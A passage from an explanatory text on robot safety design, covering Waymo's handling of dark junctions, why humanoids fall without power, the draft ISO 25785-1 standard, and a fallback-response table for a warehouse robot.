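Waymo is now giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems reasonable because the four-way-stop rule doesn't depend on a remote agent, but the change removes a human check in an unusual situation. Waymo could test whether the check is worth keeping by counting how often an agent's answer changed what a car did at a dark signal.

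### Robots that fall over when they stop

The warehouse robot stays upright if it loses power. A humanoid on two feet needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

A simple model treats the humanoid as a stiff pole balanced on its end. If its centre of mass is at height $l$ and has drifted a small distance $x$ from the point above its feet, then

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{l}\,x,$$

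where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre, a drift of 2 centimetres grows to about 23 centimetres in one second. By then the centre of mass is beyond the toes and the robot is falling. A real humanoid would also fold at the knees.

Bajrami and colleagues' rule that a humanoid must stop if its camera disconnects therefore has to mean standing still with the motors on. The robot can balance without a camera by using its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body, but it needs power and working motors. Sitting or kneeling down is more stable, but the robot has to check that nobody is in the space it will move into. If it has to fall, it could try to fall away from people, but it would need to locate them first.

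The protection that requires the least recognition is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, that distance is at least 1.7 metres in every direction, and more if its arms are raised or it is walking. The robot can't keep this distance during tasks that bring it close to people, such as handing somebody a cup of tea.

The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that must keep balancing, whether on legs or wheels. Treating them as a separate class allows requirements for balancing and falling, which a four-wheeled truck hardly needs. Because the draft covers only industrial robots, humanoids in homes will need separate rules.

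### A fallback table for the warehouse robot

Designers should decide on each trigger and response before the robot starts work. The numbers below suit the robot in the earlier examples.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before normal driving resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner sends no reading for 0.1 seconds | Brake to a stop, which takes about 1.4 metres | A technician checks the scanner |
| The scanner detects an object that the camera software can't label consistently | Treat it as a person and keep the full separation distance | The label stays the same from two viewpoints, or a worker identifies the object |
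| A tracked worker disappears | Keep the worker in the estimate as a growing circle, and brake in time to stay out of it | The sensors have covered the whole circle, or the worker reappears |
| Eight of the last ten camera images are unfamiliar | Slow to 0.25 metres per second, and stop if the scanner detects anything in the path | Ten seconds of familiar images; if they don't come within five metres, stop and call staff |
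| The bumper registers contact, or the wheels turn without moving the robot as expected | Stop and stay put, without reversing or pulling over | Somebody on site looks around and under the robot |
| Staff don't answer a call within two minutes | Stay put and sound an alarm | Staff answer, or move the robot by hand |
| Five robots call for help within a minute | Send no more robots into the aisles | A supervisor has cleared the emergency exits and restarts the robots a few at a time |

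If several rows apply, the one for contact takes priority. The robot never retreats on its own, because to do so safely it would have to detect that the way back is clear. It may therefore block an emergency exit. The designers should keep its routes away from these exits where they can, and staff need a way to push it aside when its motors are off.

The rule in the contact row will cause some needless stops, because a loose strap under a wheel triggers it just as a trapped leg does. The robot may then wait in the aisle for ten minutes until somebody comes to look, whereas the Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second.
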